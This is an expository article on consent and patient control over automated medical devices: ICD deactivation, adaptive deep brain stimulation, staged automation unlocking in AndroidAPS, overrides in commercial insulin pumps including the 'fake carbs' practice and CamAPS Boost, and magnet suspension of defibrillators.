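Other studies differ widely on how many patients know about deactivation. The systematic review *Perceptions and experiences of patients living with implantable cardioverter defibrillators* describes one study in which 68% of 294 patients knew of the option and another in which 38% of 54 did. In a third study, only 3% of 3,067 participants got full marks on a questionnaire about end-of-life issues. Some patients in interview studies thought deactivation was the same as euthanasia. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator deactivation and advance care planning*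 reports that only 27% of patients in a 2004 study and 35% in a 2018 study had discussed deactivation with a professional.

Patients can also misunderstand what the device does for them. *Attitudes of older adults with serious competing health risks*, a pilot study, asked older people with several chronic illnesses how many lives ICDs save. Nearly half expected them to save more than 50 of every 100 patients over five years, which overstates the benefit. Seven participants who had never received a shock thought the ICD had saved their life, and ten were unsure. The researchers note that such errors do not prove that doctors explained the device badly, since patients may misunderstand or forget an accurate explanation.

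### Explaining deactivation before implantation

Pitcher, Soar and colleagues, in *Cardiovascular implanted electronic devices in people towards the end of life*, set out British guidance on this gap. They recommend that doctors usually explain possible later deactivation before implanting an ICD. The explanation should cover four points:

- the present balance of benefits and harms
- how that balance may change
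- that a time may come when it is best for the shocks to stop
- what deactivation would involve

Doctors may find this hard to raise with a young person who has an inherited heart condition but no symptoms, but Pitcher and colleagues say they should still raise it. A doctor may withhold the information in exceptional cases, if giving it could cause harm, but must record the reason. Patients may also decline to hear it, and the doctor should respect and record that choice.

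They treat consent as continuing after the operation. The clinic should record what it explained about deactivation and make the record available to staff who may have to discuss it again years later. Patients should be able to raise concerns at routine reviews. Some people can understand a decision well enough to consent but may not remember the discussion, so they and those close to them should keep receiving information.

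Pitcher and colleagues found no trials on the subject, so they based their advice on expert opinion and weak evidence. The advice does fit the survey results. If patients forget or never take in part of what they hear, repeating the information at reviews should help more than giving them a longer form on the day of the operation.

### Why people accept or decline adaptive stimulation

Philosophers have worried that adaptive brain stimulation takes decisions away from the patient. Outram, Muñoz and colleagues (2021), in *Patient, Caregiver, and Decliner Perspectives on Whether to Enroll*, examined whether this mattered to people considering a trial. They interviewed 21 patients who had agreed to join, 20 of their caregivers and 10 people who had declined. The trials, at three American universities, covered Parkinson's disease, essential tremor, dystonia, Tourette syndrome and obsessive-compulsive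 disorder.

Most of those who joined hoped to feel better. Of the 41 patients and caregivers, 27 mentioned possible benefits, 20 mentioned a declining quality of life, and 12 wanted to help science or other patients. Seven of the ten who declined gave practical reasons, such as the distance to the study site or the time needed for follow-up. Five of the ten were also uneasy about trying something so new.

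Hardly anyone mentioned the automatic changes in stimulation, either as an attraction or as a worry. Outram and colleagues caution that they asked people why they enrolled or declined, so a person could have had unspoken doubts about automation. Some participants saw little extra risk in the adaptive mode compared with the brain surgery, because doctors could switch it off and return to conventional stimulation.

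The sample is small, but it suggests that people may decide based on their symptoms, the surgery and the travel, and give standing consent to the automation without having considered it. A clinician who waits for patients to ask about the automation may never discuss it, so clinicians have to raise it themselves when obtaining consent.

### Unlocking automation in stages

AndroidAPS is an open-source smartphone app that connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump and can control insulin delivery automatically. AndroidAPS's *Completing the Objectives* describes ten objectives that new users work through in stages, with each stage letting the software do more.

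| Objectives | What the user does | What the software can newly do on its own | Compulsory wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Sets up the devices, practises the controls and passes an exam | Nothing | None |
| 4–5 | Carries out at least 20 suggested changes by hand, studies how the app calculates them and sets a maximum basal rate | Nothing | 7 days |
| 6 | Checks whether the settings cause too many lows | Reduce basal insulin when glucose falls | 5 days |
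| 7 | Raises the cap on active insulin and gradually lowers the target | Add insulin to correct high glucose | 1 day |
| 8 | Reviews basal rates and ratios | Adjust for changes in insulin sensitivity | 7 days |
| 9 | Studies how small automatic boluses work | Give those boluses | 28 days |
| 10 | Writes a simple rule | Follow rules the user has written, such as a lower target before breakfast | 28 days |

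The compulsory waits add up to 76 days, and the full course usually takes longer. Exam questions may have more than one correct answer. A wrong choice locks the question for an hour, and the answers may then appear in a different order, which makes guessing slow.

During objectives 4 and 5, the user approves each change. AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features* explains that a suggestion expires after about nine minutes because it would no longer fit the person's glucose. A system that reconsiders the dose every five minutes does so about 2,000 times a week, but the user has to accept only 20 suggestions. The developers advise users to widen their target range to reduce the number of suggestions, or to turn them off at night. Approving each change helps the user learn how the software behaves, but would be too tiring as a permanent safeguard.

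The order of the stages also limits the harm from a bad setting. The software can withhold insulin at an earlier stage than it can add extra insulin, so a new user's mistakes are less likely to cause a dangerous low. During objective 6, the basal rate can rise above the user's normal rate only to make up for insulin the app withheld earlier, and the user still has to correct high glucose by hand.

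Passing the objectives does not prove that someone can use the system safely. Users may learn nothing during a required wait, and those who get stuck on the exam can ask for hints in online groups. The app's documentation gives no evidence that people who complete the objectives have fewer accidents. But the stages give users direct experience of each power before they grant the next one, which a consent form cannot do, and users can go back to an earlier objective.

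For commercial insulin controllers in the United States, the FDA requires manufacturers to have a training plan for users and healthcare providers. The plan may cover when not to use the device, how it differs from similar treatments and which patients it suits. Manufacturers must also run a study showing that intended users can operate the device safely. The rule does not require the controller to stay locked until each user has passed a test.

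American regulators review the product and its training before sale, while AndroidAPS checks each user in stages. A trained user of a commercial system may start full automation on the first day without having seen any of its suggestions. An AndroidAPS user has seen many suggestions before reaching full automation, but no manufacturer is responsible for the training. The two methods could be combined, with a regulator reviewing the stages and the software applying them to each user.

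### When the device changes after consent

Consent given at implantation can become out of date because software changes. Medtronic's brain stimulators, for example, contained a disabled adaptive mode. The FDA approved the first of these models, Percept, in June 2020, more than four years before it approved the mode, so some American patients could have carried the unused software all that time. Medtronic had marketed the mode in Japan with the same model since May 2020.

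A patient who agreed to fixed stimulation has not agreed to stimulation that adjusts automatically. The patient's existing handheld programmer displays the adaptive screens once it connects to a stimulator with the mode enabled, but a clinician still has to set the thresholds and current limits for each patient. That appointment is a natural time to ask for consent. It would be even better to tell patients before implantation that the device contains unused functions and that nobody will enable them without asking.

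Updates to software already in use may come without such an appointment. The FDA requires insulin controllers to have a mechanism for safe updates, and a manufacturer normally has to submit a significant change for review. For example, the FDA's 2025 clearance letter for the Omnipod 5 algorithm came in December, almost six months after the agency received the application.

Since the end of 2022, US law has also allowed manufacturers to agree on later changes with the FDA in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA thus gives its own kind of standing consent to a class of future updates. The patient takes no part in that agreement and might want to refuse a change even if it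 passes every test.

AndroidAPS addresses this problem in a small way. When developers add a feature, they may also add an exam question, which appears as incomplete after the update. Users keep the functions they have already unlocked while they work on it. A commercial manufacturer could do something similar and ask for fresh consent only when an update lets the controller deliver more, gives it a new kind of action or sends data to someone new. A correction that makes the device behave as promised would need only a notice, since asking for consent to every update would again create too many approvals.

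### Battery replacement as a decision point

When an ICD's battery runs down, replacing the device requires another operation. Pitcher and colleagues see this as a chance to review whether the patient still benefits from the ICD. They warn against arranging a replacement on technical grounds alone, because the clinic that checks the battery may not know about a new cancer or the patient's wishes. Patients who have already chosen deactivation do not need a new device unless they depend on the ICD for pacing.

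Many patients reach this point poorly prepared. *Patients' knowledge and attitudes regarding living with implantable electronic devices* reports a survey of 1,644 people with cardiac implants in seven European countries. Of these, 90% knew which kind of device they had, but 42% needed more information about replacing the battery. *Octo- and nonagenarians' outlook on life and death* reports that only a minority of Swedish ICD recipients in their eighties and nineties had discussed what replacement would mean. Two thirds wanted a new battery whatever their age, and half wanted one even if they were seriously ill.

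Those answers may reflect settled wishes, and a review of consent should not assume that an old or ill patient will want to stop. But a review that waits for the battery to be replaced can come too late, because a patient may become seriously ill years before the battery runs down. A longer-lasting battery would delay the conversation further. It is better to review consent on a schedule and after major changes in health, and also when the battery is replaced.

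### When a trial ends

People who join a trial of an implant risk losing support while the device is still inside them. A person can stop taking an experimental drug, but cannot remove a brain stimulator or replace its battery on their own. *Regulating Posttrial Access to In-Dwelling Class III Neural Devices* (2022), a book chapter on American law and ethics, describes a trial of stimulation for severe depression in which the company had agreed to pay for removing the device and to keep supplying batteries. Many participants felt that the stimulation helped them, but the trial as a whole failed. Those who wanted to keep the device had to pay for its maintenance and their care themselves.

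The courts have given participants little help. In the mid-2000s, people who believed that an experimental drug for Parkinson's disease had helped them sued the company for continued access. They lost because their consent agreement was with the researchers and not the company, the company had promised them nothing, and the court did not accept that the company had a special duty to act in their interest. It is unclear how judges would apply these drug cases to an implant, but the cases show that a consent form may not bind the organisation that controls its batteries, parts and software.

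The chapter includes early results from interviews with participants in a trial of brain stimulation for traumatic brain injury. One asked an insurer about the cost of batteries before enrolling. Another began to worry only after the operation, when the benefit was so great that they never wanted the device turned off. This participant wanted researchers to warn future volunteers that losing the stimulation could mean returning to their old self. Volunteers may find it hard to judge how much continued support matters before they know whether the device works.

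The chapter proposes that researchers explain plans for maintenance, upgrades and removal as part of continuing consent. It would also require sponsors to set aside money for repairs, maintenance and removal at the start of a trial, under FDA oversight. Critics object that such duties raise the cost of research and could discourage companies from running trials. The chapter responds that the cost would probably be a small part of total development spending. It gives no figures, but the case for the fund does not depend only on the cost, because telling volunteers that nobody will pay for a new battery does not provide them with one.

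### When stimulation affects the patient's judgement

Brain stimulation adds a further difficulty because it can affect the mind that gives or withdraws consent. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, distinguish two ways this can happen. Stimulation may cause a patient to gain or lose the mental capacity needed to make a decision. Or it may leave capacity intact but change which option the patient chooses.

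Under the law of England and Wales, patients have the capacity to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate their choice. Meier and D'Sa describe a real patient with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator relieved his movement symptoms but impaired his judgement so badly that he had to enter a psychiatric hospital. Doctors switched the stimulator off to discuss his treatment with him. With his judgement restored but his movement severely limited, he chose to live in the hospital with the stimulator on, knowing that he would lose the ability to make later decisions.

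In a fictional example of the subtler effect, Ruth has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and must choose between two operations for bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, her mood is low and she rejects the harder operation that might prolong her life, but with it off, she feels able to face that operation. She is capable of making the decision both times, so an ordinary assessment would accept whichever answer she gave.

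Most effects of stimulation wear off within hours, so Meier and D'Sa propose a cross-check. If a patient appears to lack capacity, doctors should switch the stimulator to the opposite state at least once and assess the patient again. If the patient has capacity, doctors should offer to repeat the question in the other state. If the answers match, the matter is settled. If they differ, Meier and D'Sa suggest five ways to proceed and find a weakness in each.

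| Which decision to follow | Reason for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The one made in the stimulator's usual state | The patient lives mostly in that state | The settings may have to change later |
| The latest | It allows most time for reflection | The patient may have spent little time in that state |
| The earliest | It often comes from the usual state | It allows least reflection, and the law lets patients change their minds |
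| The one made after the patient reviews their reasons from both states | It brings both sets of reasons together | It takes a long time, and the patient is always in one state or the other while judging |
| A redesigned treatment that the patient accepts in both states | It removes the conflict | No such treatment may exist, or it may leave too little real choice |

They do not say which self should prevail in general, because that would require a theory of which self is authentic. Switching the stimulator off does not necessarily reveal the authentic self. Someone who has lived with stimulation for ten years may regard who they are with it as their real self. Scarring and longer-term changes in the brain also remain when the device is off, so switching it off does not return the person to how they were before surgery.

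The cross-check can itself cause harm, because switching off a stimulator may bring back severe symptoms. The risk is greater when the stimulator treats a psychiatric disorder. Meier and D'Sa therefore say that doctors may only recommend the check to patients who have capacity, and must not assume that people with stimulators lack it. They want patients to hear before implantation, and again whenever they face a new procedure, that the device may affect their later decisions. Their proposal is reasoned but untested, and nobody yet knows how often patients would change their answers or whether they would be happier with the results.

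Adaptive stimulation would make the check harder. The device may deliver 2.0 milliamps during one consultation and 3.0 during the next, so a patient could give two different answers with the stimulator in the same mode. A clinician can also pause the adaptive mode, which leaves a fixed current and provides a third state to compare. For an important decision, the clinician could ask the question during fixed stimulation and again in the adaptive mode, noting the current each time. The clinician would then switch the stimulator off only if the answers differ and the patient agrees.

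## Patient overrides in automated insulin delivery

People who use automated insulin delivery sometimes know things that the glucose readings don't show. They may be about to go for a run, be getting a fever, or have taken paracetamol, which makes some sensors read falsely high. An override lets them act on what they know. Some overrides only change the glucose level the controller aims for. Others let users choose a dose or switch the controller off, and users then take over some of the controller's work.

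### Overrides in five American systems

The table lists what users of each system can change from day to day. It is based mainly on the July 2026 comparison by ADCES. Glucose values are in mg/dL.

| System | Targets within one day | Temporary modes | Can the user change a suggested dose? | Can it run as an ordinary pump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | One | Temp Target: 150 for 30 minutes to 24 hours, with no automatic correction boluses | No | Yes |
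| Omnipod 5 | Several | Activity: 150 for 1 to 24 hours, with about half the usual automatic insulin | Yes | Yes |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi (Control-IQ) | One standard range | Exercise: 140–160. Sleep: 112.5–120, with no automatic correction boluses | Yes | Yes |
| twiist | Several | Workout: a range within 87–250. Pre-Meal: a range within 67–130 for up to an hour | Yes | Yes |
| iLet | Up to two | None, but the user can pause insulin | No, and there are no manual doses | No |

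Changing the glucose target gives the user the least control, because the controller still calculates every automatic dose. Someone whose glucose tends to go too low at night can set Omnipod 5 or twiist to use a higher target from midnight until morning. The MiniMed 780G uses the same target around the clock, so its user would have to turn on a temporary target each night.

Exercise modes raise the target and reduce insulin, but they work only if the user plans ahead, because insulin delivered in the past few hours is still acting. Stony Brook Medicine (2023) recommends turning on the mode one to two hours before exercise and leaving it on for several hours afterwards if a delayed low is a concern. A user changing pumps could easily miss that the 780G stops its automatic correction boluses while the temporary target is on, whereas Control-IQ, the controller in Tandem's pumps, may still give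 them during exercise.

Control-IQ's Sleep mode narrows the target range, which increases basal insulin, and stops automatic correction boluses. A sleeping user therefore gets closer control through small adjustments, without larger single doses.

Most of these modes let users request less insulin, and requesting more is harder. The Pre-Meal mode on twiist lowers the target range for up to an hour before eating. Tandem users can save several profiles with different basal rates and correction settings, and ADCES suggests switching profiles during illness or at certain points in the menstrual cycle. The controller then keeps responding to glucose, using the selected profile's settings.

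A user can also correct the information the controller uses. twiist's *It Fits* describes how users can revise a carbohydrate entry before, during or after a meal. They can enter how long the food will take to absorb by choosing a lollipop symbol for half an hour, a taco for three hours or a pizza for five. Someone who leaves half the pizza can lower the carbohydrate entry, and the controller recalculates based on what they ate.

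### Changing a suggested dose

When a user enters a meal or a high reading, most pumps suggest a bolus. On Omnipod 5, twiist and the Tandem pumps, the user can deliver a different amount. If glucose is below 110 mg/dL, Control-IQ offers to reduce the meal bolus, and the user can accept the reduction or keep the full dose.

ADCES advises against changing the suggested dose on any of these systems, with possible exceptions, because the calculator subtracts insulin that is still working, including the extra insulin the controller has delivered automatically. People find this subtraction hard to do in their heads, particularly when they did not notice the controller's doses.

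Control-IQ, for example, automatically delivers only 60% of the full calculated correction dose, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. If a person's glucose is 210 mg/dL, the correction target is 110, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, the full correction is 2 units and the automatic one is 1.2.

1. The full correction is 100 ÷ 50 = 2.0 units.
2. The controller automatically gives 60% of it, or 1.2 units.
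3. If the user opens the bolus menu soon afterwards, the calculator subtracts those 1.2 units and suggests 0.8.
4. A user who changes 0.8 to 2.0 has 3.2 units at work in total, enough to lower glucose by 160 mg/dL, to 50.

Giving a second correction dose before the first has finished working is a mistake clinicians call stacking. The controller would cut basal insulin as glucose fell, which might prevent some of the drop. *A Guide to Using the T-Slim Insulin Pump with Control IQ*, a leaflet from the British hospital trust University Hospitals of Morecambe Bay, tells families to avoid manual corrections. It adds that they should suspect the cannula, the small tube under the skin, if glucose rises unexpectedly or is slow to come down. The cannula can stop working without setting off an alarm, and giving more insulin through a blocked one does not help.

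The 780G is stricter than the other three systems that give manual boluses. In automatic mode, users can request a correction but can deliver only the amount the pump calculates. The pump recommends none if glucose is under 120 mg/dL or if the active insulin is already enough.

### Pausing insulin and leaving automation

A pause stops both the controller and the insulin. The 780G's Suspend All Delivery command halts both basal and bolus insulin (Medtronic MiniMed, 2026). Tandem pumps have a Stop Insulin command in the options menu. A long pause is dangerous because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

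When a caregiver locks the 780G insulin pump, a child can't give a bolus or change the settings, but can still stop a bolus or suspend all insulin. Letting the child stop insulin makes sense for an emergency, but the child could also suspend it by accident, so the caregiver still has to watch a locked pump.

Omnipod's *Manual Mode* explains that Omnipod 5 users must switch to Manual Mode before they can pause insulin or edit their basal programs. In this mode the pump follows a preset basal schedule and does not respond to the sensor, although the user can still see the readings. A user who restarts insulin after a pause but forgets to switch automation back on will unintentionally stay on the preset schedule.

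Tandem's pumps have a similar restriction on temporary basal rates. Users can set a rate between 0% and 250% of normal for up to 72 hours, but only with Control-IQ off, according to ADCES. A person with flu who wants 130% of their usual basal rate for a day would therefore have to give up automatic insulin reductions overnight. They could avoid this by switching profiles if they had already set up a suitable one.

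Users can turn off automation on four of the five systems. Devices can also turn it off themselves, for example after losing the sensor signal. The iLet has no ordinary pump mode to return to, because nobody programs basal rates or meal ratios into it.

### The iLet and the case against manual doses

The iLet calculates every dose. Its user announces a meal as breakfast, lunch or dinner and describes the amount of carbohydrate as "usual", "more" or "less". Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Guide* (2025) defines "more" as about one and a half times the person's usual amount for that meal, and "less" as about half. The user can cancel the resulting bolus during delivery but can't choose its size. Over time the controller adjusts its meal doses based on what happened after earlier announcements.

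This design removes several kinds of error. Texas Children's lists among its advantages that users no longer have to decide the size or timing of corrections and can't stack them. They also don't have to count carbohydrate precisely, which many people find difficult. Beta Bionics presented the reduced burden as the main benefit when it launched the device. There is also a technical reason to keep users' own doses out, because a controller that learns from the effects of its doses would misjudge those effects if the user had added insulin it had no record of.

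The drawback affects people who have good reason to think the dose is too small. They can lower the target or wait. Beta Bionics tells users with high glucose to check the sensor, the insulin and the infusion set, and not to take extra insulin by other means unless their clinician directs it. This advice is sound when the tubing has failed, but it leaves an experienced user with a fever few options. Material from Texas Children's describes an earlier iLet as having no way to suspend insulin. The current version has a pause, which suggests that users still need a way to stop automatic dosing.

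Trials have shown that the iLet works, but not that it works because it forbids manual doses. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a 13-week trial in 165 children and adolescents, in which the iLet increased time in the healthy glucose range by 10 percentage points, or nearly two and a half hours a day, compared with standard care. But the iLet differs from standard care in many ways, and the trial did not compare it with the same controller with manual doses allowed.

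Researchers have tested rough meal descriptions, one part of the design, on other systems. In a trial of the 780G described in the same review, adolescents who chose among three fixed meal sizes spent 73.5% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 80.3% for those who counted carbohydrates, a difference of about an hour and forty minutes a day.

*Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery*, a Swiss trial of the CamAPS FX system, found almost no difference in glucose control between simplified meal announcements and carbohydrate counting. It assigned 46 people aged 12 to 20 to three months of each method in random order. Time in range was 69.9% with simplified announcements and 70.7% with counting. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, and the confidence interval excluded a loss of more than 2.4 points, well within the 5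 points the researchers had decided to tolerate. Time in low glucose was also similar.

These trials suggest that some controllers can manage with less precise meal information than others. They do not settle whether users should be able to add a correction, because simplifying what people enter is different from removing their power to act on a high reading. Removing meal announcements altogether has had mixed results. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review, found that systems without meal announcements sometimes did better than hybrids and sometimes did no better or worse.

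### Entering carbohydrate that nobody ate

Users who can't change the dose directly can still influence it by entering false information. People with high glucose sometimes tell the pump they are eating when they are not, so that it gives a meal bolus. They call these entries "fake carbs".

Suppose a person's glucose is 260 mg/dL. They need 1 unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. They enter 30 g of carbohydrate that they have not eaten.

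30 g ÷ 10 g per unit = 3 units

3 units × 50 mg/dL per unit = 150 mg/dL

On its own, this would bring their glucose to 110 mg/dL, which is probably what they intended. But the controller has been responding to the same high reading. If it has already given 1 unit that has yet to act, glucose will fall by another 50 mg/dL, to 60, which is low.

The usual protection against insulin stacking is weaker when the carbohydrate entry is false. A bolus calculator subtracts active insulin from a correction dose but generally not from a meal dose, because the food will need insulin. The 780G may reduce a meal bolus if it predicts low glucose afterwards, but the false entry would make that prediction less likely.

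The controller can respond later by withholding basal insulin. *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas* gives an idea of how much this helps. When researchers deliberately overestimated a 45 g meal, the median bolus rose from 4.8 to 8.4 units and the median basal insulin fell from 5.7 to 4.3 units. The reduction, which narrowly missed statistical significance, offset roughly two fifths of the extra insulin, mostly two to three hours after the meal. In the researchers' simulations, overestimated boluses did not increase time in low glucose. However, this system could also deliver glucagon, which the five American systems cannot, and its users had eaten a meal.

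ADCES warns 780G users that false entries also lead to more lows and more variable glucose. They leave meals in the pump's history that never happened, so a clinician who uses that history to adjust the meal settings may adjust them wrongly. On the iLet, a false meal announcement can also distort later doses because the controller adapts to it. Beta Bionics tells users never to correct high glucose by announcing a meal. It also tells them never to do so with the command that fills the tubing with insulin, which it calls extremely dangerous. The company presumably gives these warnings because it expects some users to look for a way around the lack of a manual bolus.

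It is unclear how common the practice is. *Does minimed 780G insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?* (Atik-Altinok, Mansuroglu and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 people aged 5 to 22 who had started using the 780G. It compared the carbohydrate entered in the pump with three-day diaries of food the families had weighed.

| | Entered in the pump (g a day) | Recorded in the diary (g a day) | Difference |
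|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | 220.9 | 184.7 | 36.2 |
| After 6 months | 230.1 | 184.3 | 45.8 |

At six months, users were entering about a quarter more carbohydrate into the pump than their diaries listed. For someone who takes 1 unit of insulin per 10 g, that is about 4.6 extra units a day. Atik-Altinok and colleagues suspect that users were entering false carbohydrate amounts to bring down high glucose after forgetting a meal bolus.

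The gap alone can't establish this. Families may have left food out of the diaries, and nobody asked users whether they had made false entries. The differences also varied widely between people, so a few heavy users could account for much of the average. The baseline figures don't settle the question, because the article describes the two amounts as similar before automation but gives 119.2 g for the pump and 187.4 g for the diary.

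Median time in range for the group as a whole rose slightly, from 79% before automation to 81% at six months. Atik-Altinok and colleagues report that at six months, people whose diets contained a smaller share of carbohydrate spent more time with low blood glucose, and suggest that tricking the system may be the cause. This is weak evidence, because the correlation is with what people ate rather than with the carbohydrates they made up.

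A trial in Athens should give a more direct answer. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Fake Carbs Practice With AID System* describes a plan to enrol 40 children and adolescents who use the 780G and habitually enter false carbohydrate. Each will continue the practice for two weeks and stop for two weeks, in random order, logging every false entry and any low glucose that follows. The researchers expect that false entries will not improve time in range. The trial will not show how common the practice is, because it is recruiting only people who already do it. It also excludes anyone with recent hypoglycaemia, who might be the people most at risk.

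People enter false carbohydrates even on systems that allow almost any manual change, so restrictive pumps don't fully explain the practice. In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, a 46-year-old woman who used AndroidAPS, the open-source app, described what she did when her need for insulin rose. She had tried changing her whole profile without success, so she now raised her basal rate and, if that failed, added some false carbohydrate so that the loop "reacts a little more aggressively". She could have given herself a bolus, but she seems to have wanted the controller to respond more strongly for a while, and the false entry was a crude way to make it do so.

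### Boost

CamAPS FX users can request more insulin with a command called Boost. While Boost is on, the controller calculates doses as if insulin needs were about 35% higher than usual. The glucose target stays the same, and the controller continues to respond to sensor readings. Boost ends when the user's chosen time runs out, or earlier if glucose reaches the target. The opposite command, Ease-off, raises the target, reduces insulin and stops delivery if glucose drops below 126 mg/dL.

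*Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* examined whether Boost causes more low glucose. The study used data from four earlier randomised trials in which people had used CamAPS FX at home for at least eight weeks. The data covered 7,983 days from 143 participants aged 1 to 80.

The study compared each person's days with Boost to their own days without it. A Boost day, counted from midnight to midnight, had at least 30 minutes of Boost, and a comparison day had none. The study excluded days with 1 to 29 minutes of Boost and days when the controller ran less than 70% of the time, then kept only people with at least ten days of each kind.

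This left 76 people: 24 children aged 1 to 7, 19 aged 10 to 17, 13 adults aged 24 to 55 and 20 aged 60 to 80. Together they had 1,785 Boost days and 2,148 comparison days. On a typical Boost day, the command was on for 103 minutes.

| | Boost days | Days without Boost | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.18% | 3.28% | −0.10 points (−0.28 to 0.07) |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.60% | 0.57% | 0.03 points (−0.04 to 0.09) |
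| Time above 300 mg/dL | 2.37% | 0.98% | 1.39 points (1.01 to 1.77) |
| Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | 69.1% | 78.6% | −9.5 points (−11.8 to −7.2) |
| Average glucose | 153.3 mg/dL | 138.9 mg/dL | 14.6 mg/dL (12.1 to 16.9) |

People's glucose was below 70 mg/dL for about 46 minutes on Boost days and 47 minutes on other days. The upper limit of the confidence interval was an average increase of about one minute a day. Glucose was higher and more variable on Boost days, almost certainly because people switched Boost on when their glucose was already high.

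The comparison of lows could miss harm from Boost, though. Insulin acts for hours, so a Boost at ten in the evening could cause a low at one in the morning, which the analysis would count towards the next day. Days with unusually high glucose might also have had fewer lows than normal without Boost, so similar totals could hide a small harm. The researchers acknowledge that they might have missed delayed lows, and that the design can't show whether Boost brought glucose down faster. They did not record why people used it. Since they kept only frequent users, the results may not apply to someone who tries it once during an illness.

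A much larger study of everyday use found nothing to contradict them. *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″* (Royston, Bergford and colleagues, 2024) analysed a year of data from 7,464 users. The typical user switched Boost on 4.3 times a week for about an hour, and Ease-off 2.4 times a week for somewhat longer. Parents of children under seven used both most often.

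Average glucose at the start of a Boost was 229 mg/dL, and the median user spent none of the Boost period below 70 mg/dL. This is weak evidence that Boost is safe, because glucose that starts so high seldom becomes low within an hour, and the study did not measure the hours after the Boost period. Users spent 7.0% of Ease-off periods below 70 mg/dL, compared with 2.1% when neither command was on. That difference may make Ease-off look riskier than it is, because users tend to choose it when they expect to go low.

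Neither study compared Boost with a manual correction given in the same situation, so the case for Boost over a manual dose rests mainly on how it works. In the earlier example, the person entered a made-up 30 g of carbohydrate and received 3 units at once, enough to lower glucose by 150 mg/dL. If the person had used Boost instead, it might have raised delivery from 1.5 units an hour to about 2.0. If glucose then started to fall quickly after 20 minutes and the controller cut delivery, the person would have received less than 0.2 extra units, enough to lower glucose by under 10 mg/dL.

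Some people will still want a bolus, because an extra half unit an hour does little for someone at 300 mg/dL who has missed a meal dose. Royston and colleagues found that average glucose during Boost was almost the same as at the start. Boost suits a need for extra insulin that lasts for hours, as during a mild illness. For a missed meal dose, a suggested bolus that accounts for insulin still active in the body is probably better.

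Boost can't undo an earlier override. Royston and colleagues found one episode of severe low glucose while Boost was on, which they attributed to an overly large manual correction the user had given shortly before starting it. A controller can stop adding insulin when glucose falls, but this user had already injected too much and then asked for more. A safer design would check for a recent manual bolus before starting Boost, and either warn the user or wait until most of that insulin had acted.

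## Stopping an implantable defibrillator

A person with an ICD has no button for refusing a shock, because they would have only seconds to press it and may already have fainted. A patient who is still awake can't reliably tell by feel whether the rhythm is about to become fatal. Someone who feared the pain could press such a button at the start of ventricular fibrillation and then lose consciousness with the treatment switched off. People who want no more shocks therefore have to arrange beforehand to have them turned off, or someone beside them has to interrupt the device with a magnet.

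### Atrial defibrillators that patients could trigger

Around 2000, some patients with atrial fibrillation did have a shock button, because their treatment could wait. This disordered rhythm of the heart's upper chambers causes palpitations and can lead to a stroke, but it seldom kills within minutes. Doctors first implanted a stand-alone atrial defibrillator in a patient in 1995, according to *Towards Low Energy Atrial Defibrillation*. Some later models could also treat dangerous ventricular rhythms.

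HMP Global Learning Network describes a hand-held activator the size of a keychain. The patient pressed one button to check the rhythm and, if the implant confirmed an atrial arrhythmia, could press another to deliver a shock. Patients could instead have automatic shocks, or use both methods. In the early study covered by Relias Media's *The Atrioverter*, patients first had to receive their shocks under medical observation. Those whose treatment succeeded could then activate the device themselves, and most preferred this to automatic operation.

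*Non-pharmacological Treatment of Atrial Fibrillation* cites a study that followed 51 patients for eight months. The device's shocks ended 96% of 227 episodes of atrial fibrillation and never set off a ventricular arrhythmia. In 27% of episodes, though, the patient needed several shocks because the fibrillation soon returned.

Pain was the main obstacle to using atrial defibrillators. El Khoury and Bhakta, in *Is An Atrial Defibrillator Still An Option In Treating Patients*, report that ending an episode of atrial fibrillation took about 1.8 joules in patients whose fibrillation came and went and 3.6 joules in those with persistent fibrillation. Most patients found 3 joules or more intolerable, and discomfort could begin at about 0.1 joules. A second shock felt worse than the first, whatever its energy. Even so, more than 80% of patients in one study said they would tolerate a monthly shock,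 and about 45% would accept a weekly one.

*Improving the Acceptability of the Atrial Defibrillator* (Sulke, Ujhelyi and colleagues, 2004) compared patient-activated shocks with automatic night-time shocks, with and without sedation, in a crossover trial. Reviewing this research, El Khoury and Bhakta conclude that most patients tolerated automatic night-time treatment, but some were still awake when the shock came and others began to sleep badly. Night shocks may have made patients less anxious, but they hurt just as much. The best remedy was oral midazolam, a sedative, partly because it left patients with little memory of the shock. This is an option only when treatment can wait for the pill to work.

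Patients' quality of life improved after they received an atrial defibrillator, and their anxiety and depression did not get worse. El Khoury and Bhakta note that quality of life also improved in patients who never received a shock, which suggests a placebo effect, so the improvement may not have come from patients' control over their shocks. The studies were also small.

These devices never became common. Catheter ablation, which destroys the tissue that triggers the arrhythmia, offered many patients an alternative without a permanent implant. The first stand-alone model also left the market after another company bought its manufacturer.

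### Suspending shocks with a magnet

Anyone can interrupt most ICDs by taping a ring-shaped medical magnet to the skin over the implant. While the magnet is in place, the device stops treating fast rhythms, so it delivers neither shocks nor the rapid pacing it would usually try first. It normally continues to pace a heart that beats too slowly. Shock therapy resumes when someone removes the magnet.

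A 2017 guide for health professionals, CorHealth Ontario's *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator (ICD) Deactivation*, lists the usual response by manufacturer.

| Manufacturer | Shocks and rapid pacing | Sound when the magnet is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Abbott (formerly St. Jude Medical) | Suspended | None |
| Biotronik | Suspended, with an 8-hour limit on some models | None |
| Boston Scientific | Suspended | Beeping |
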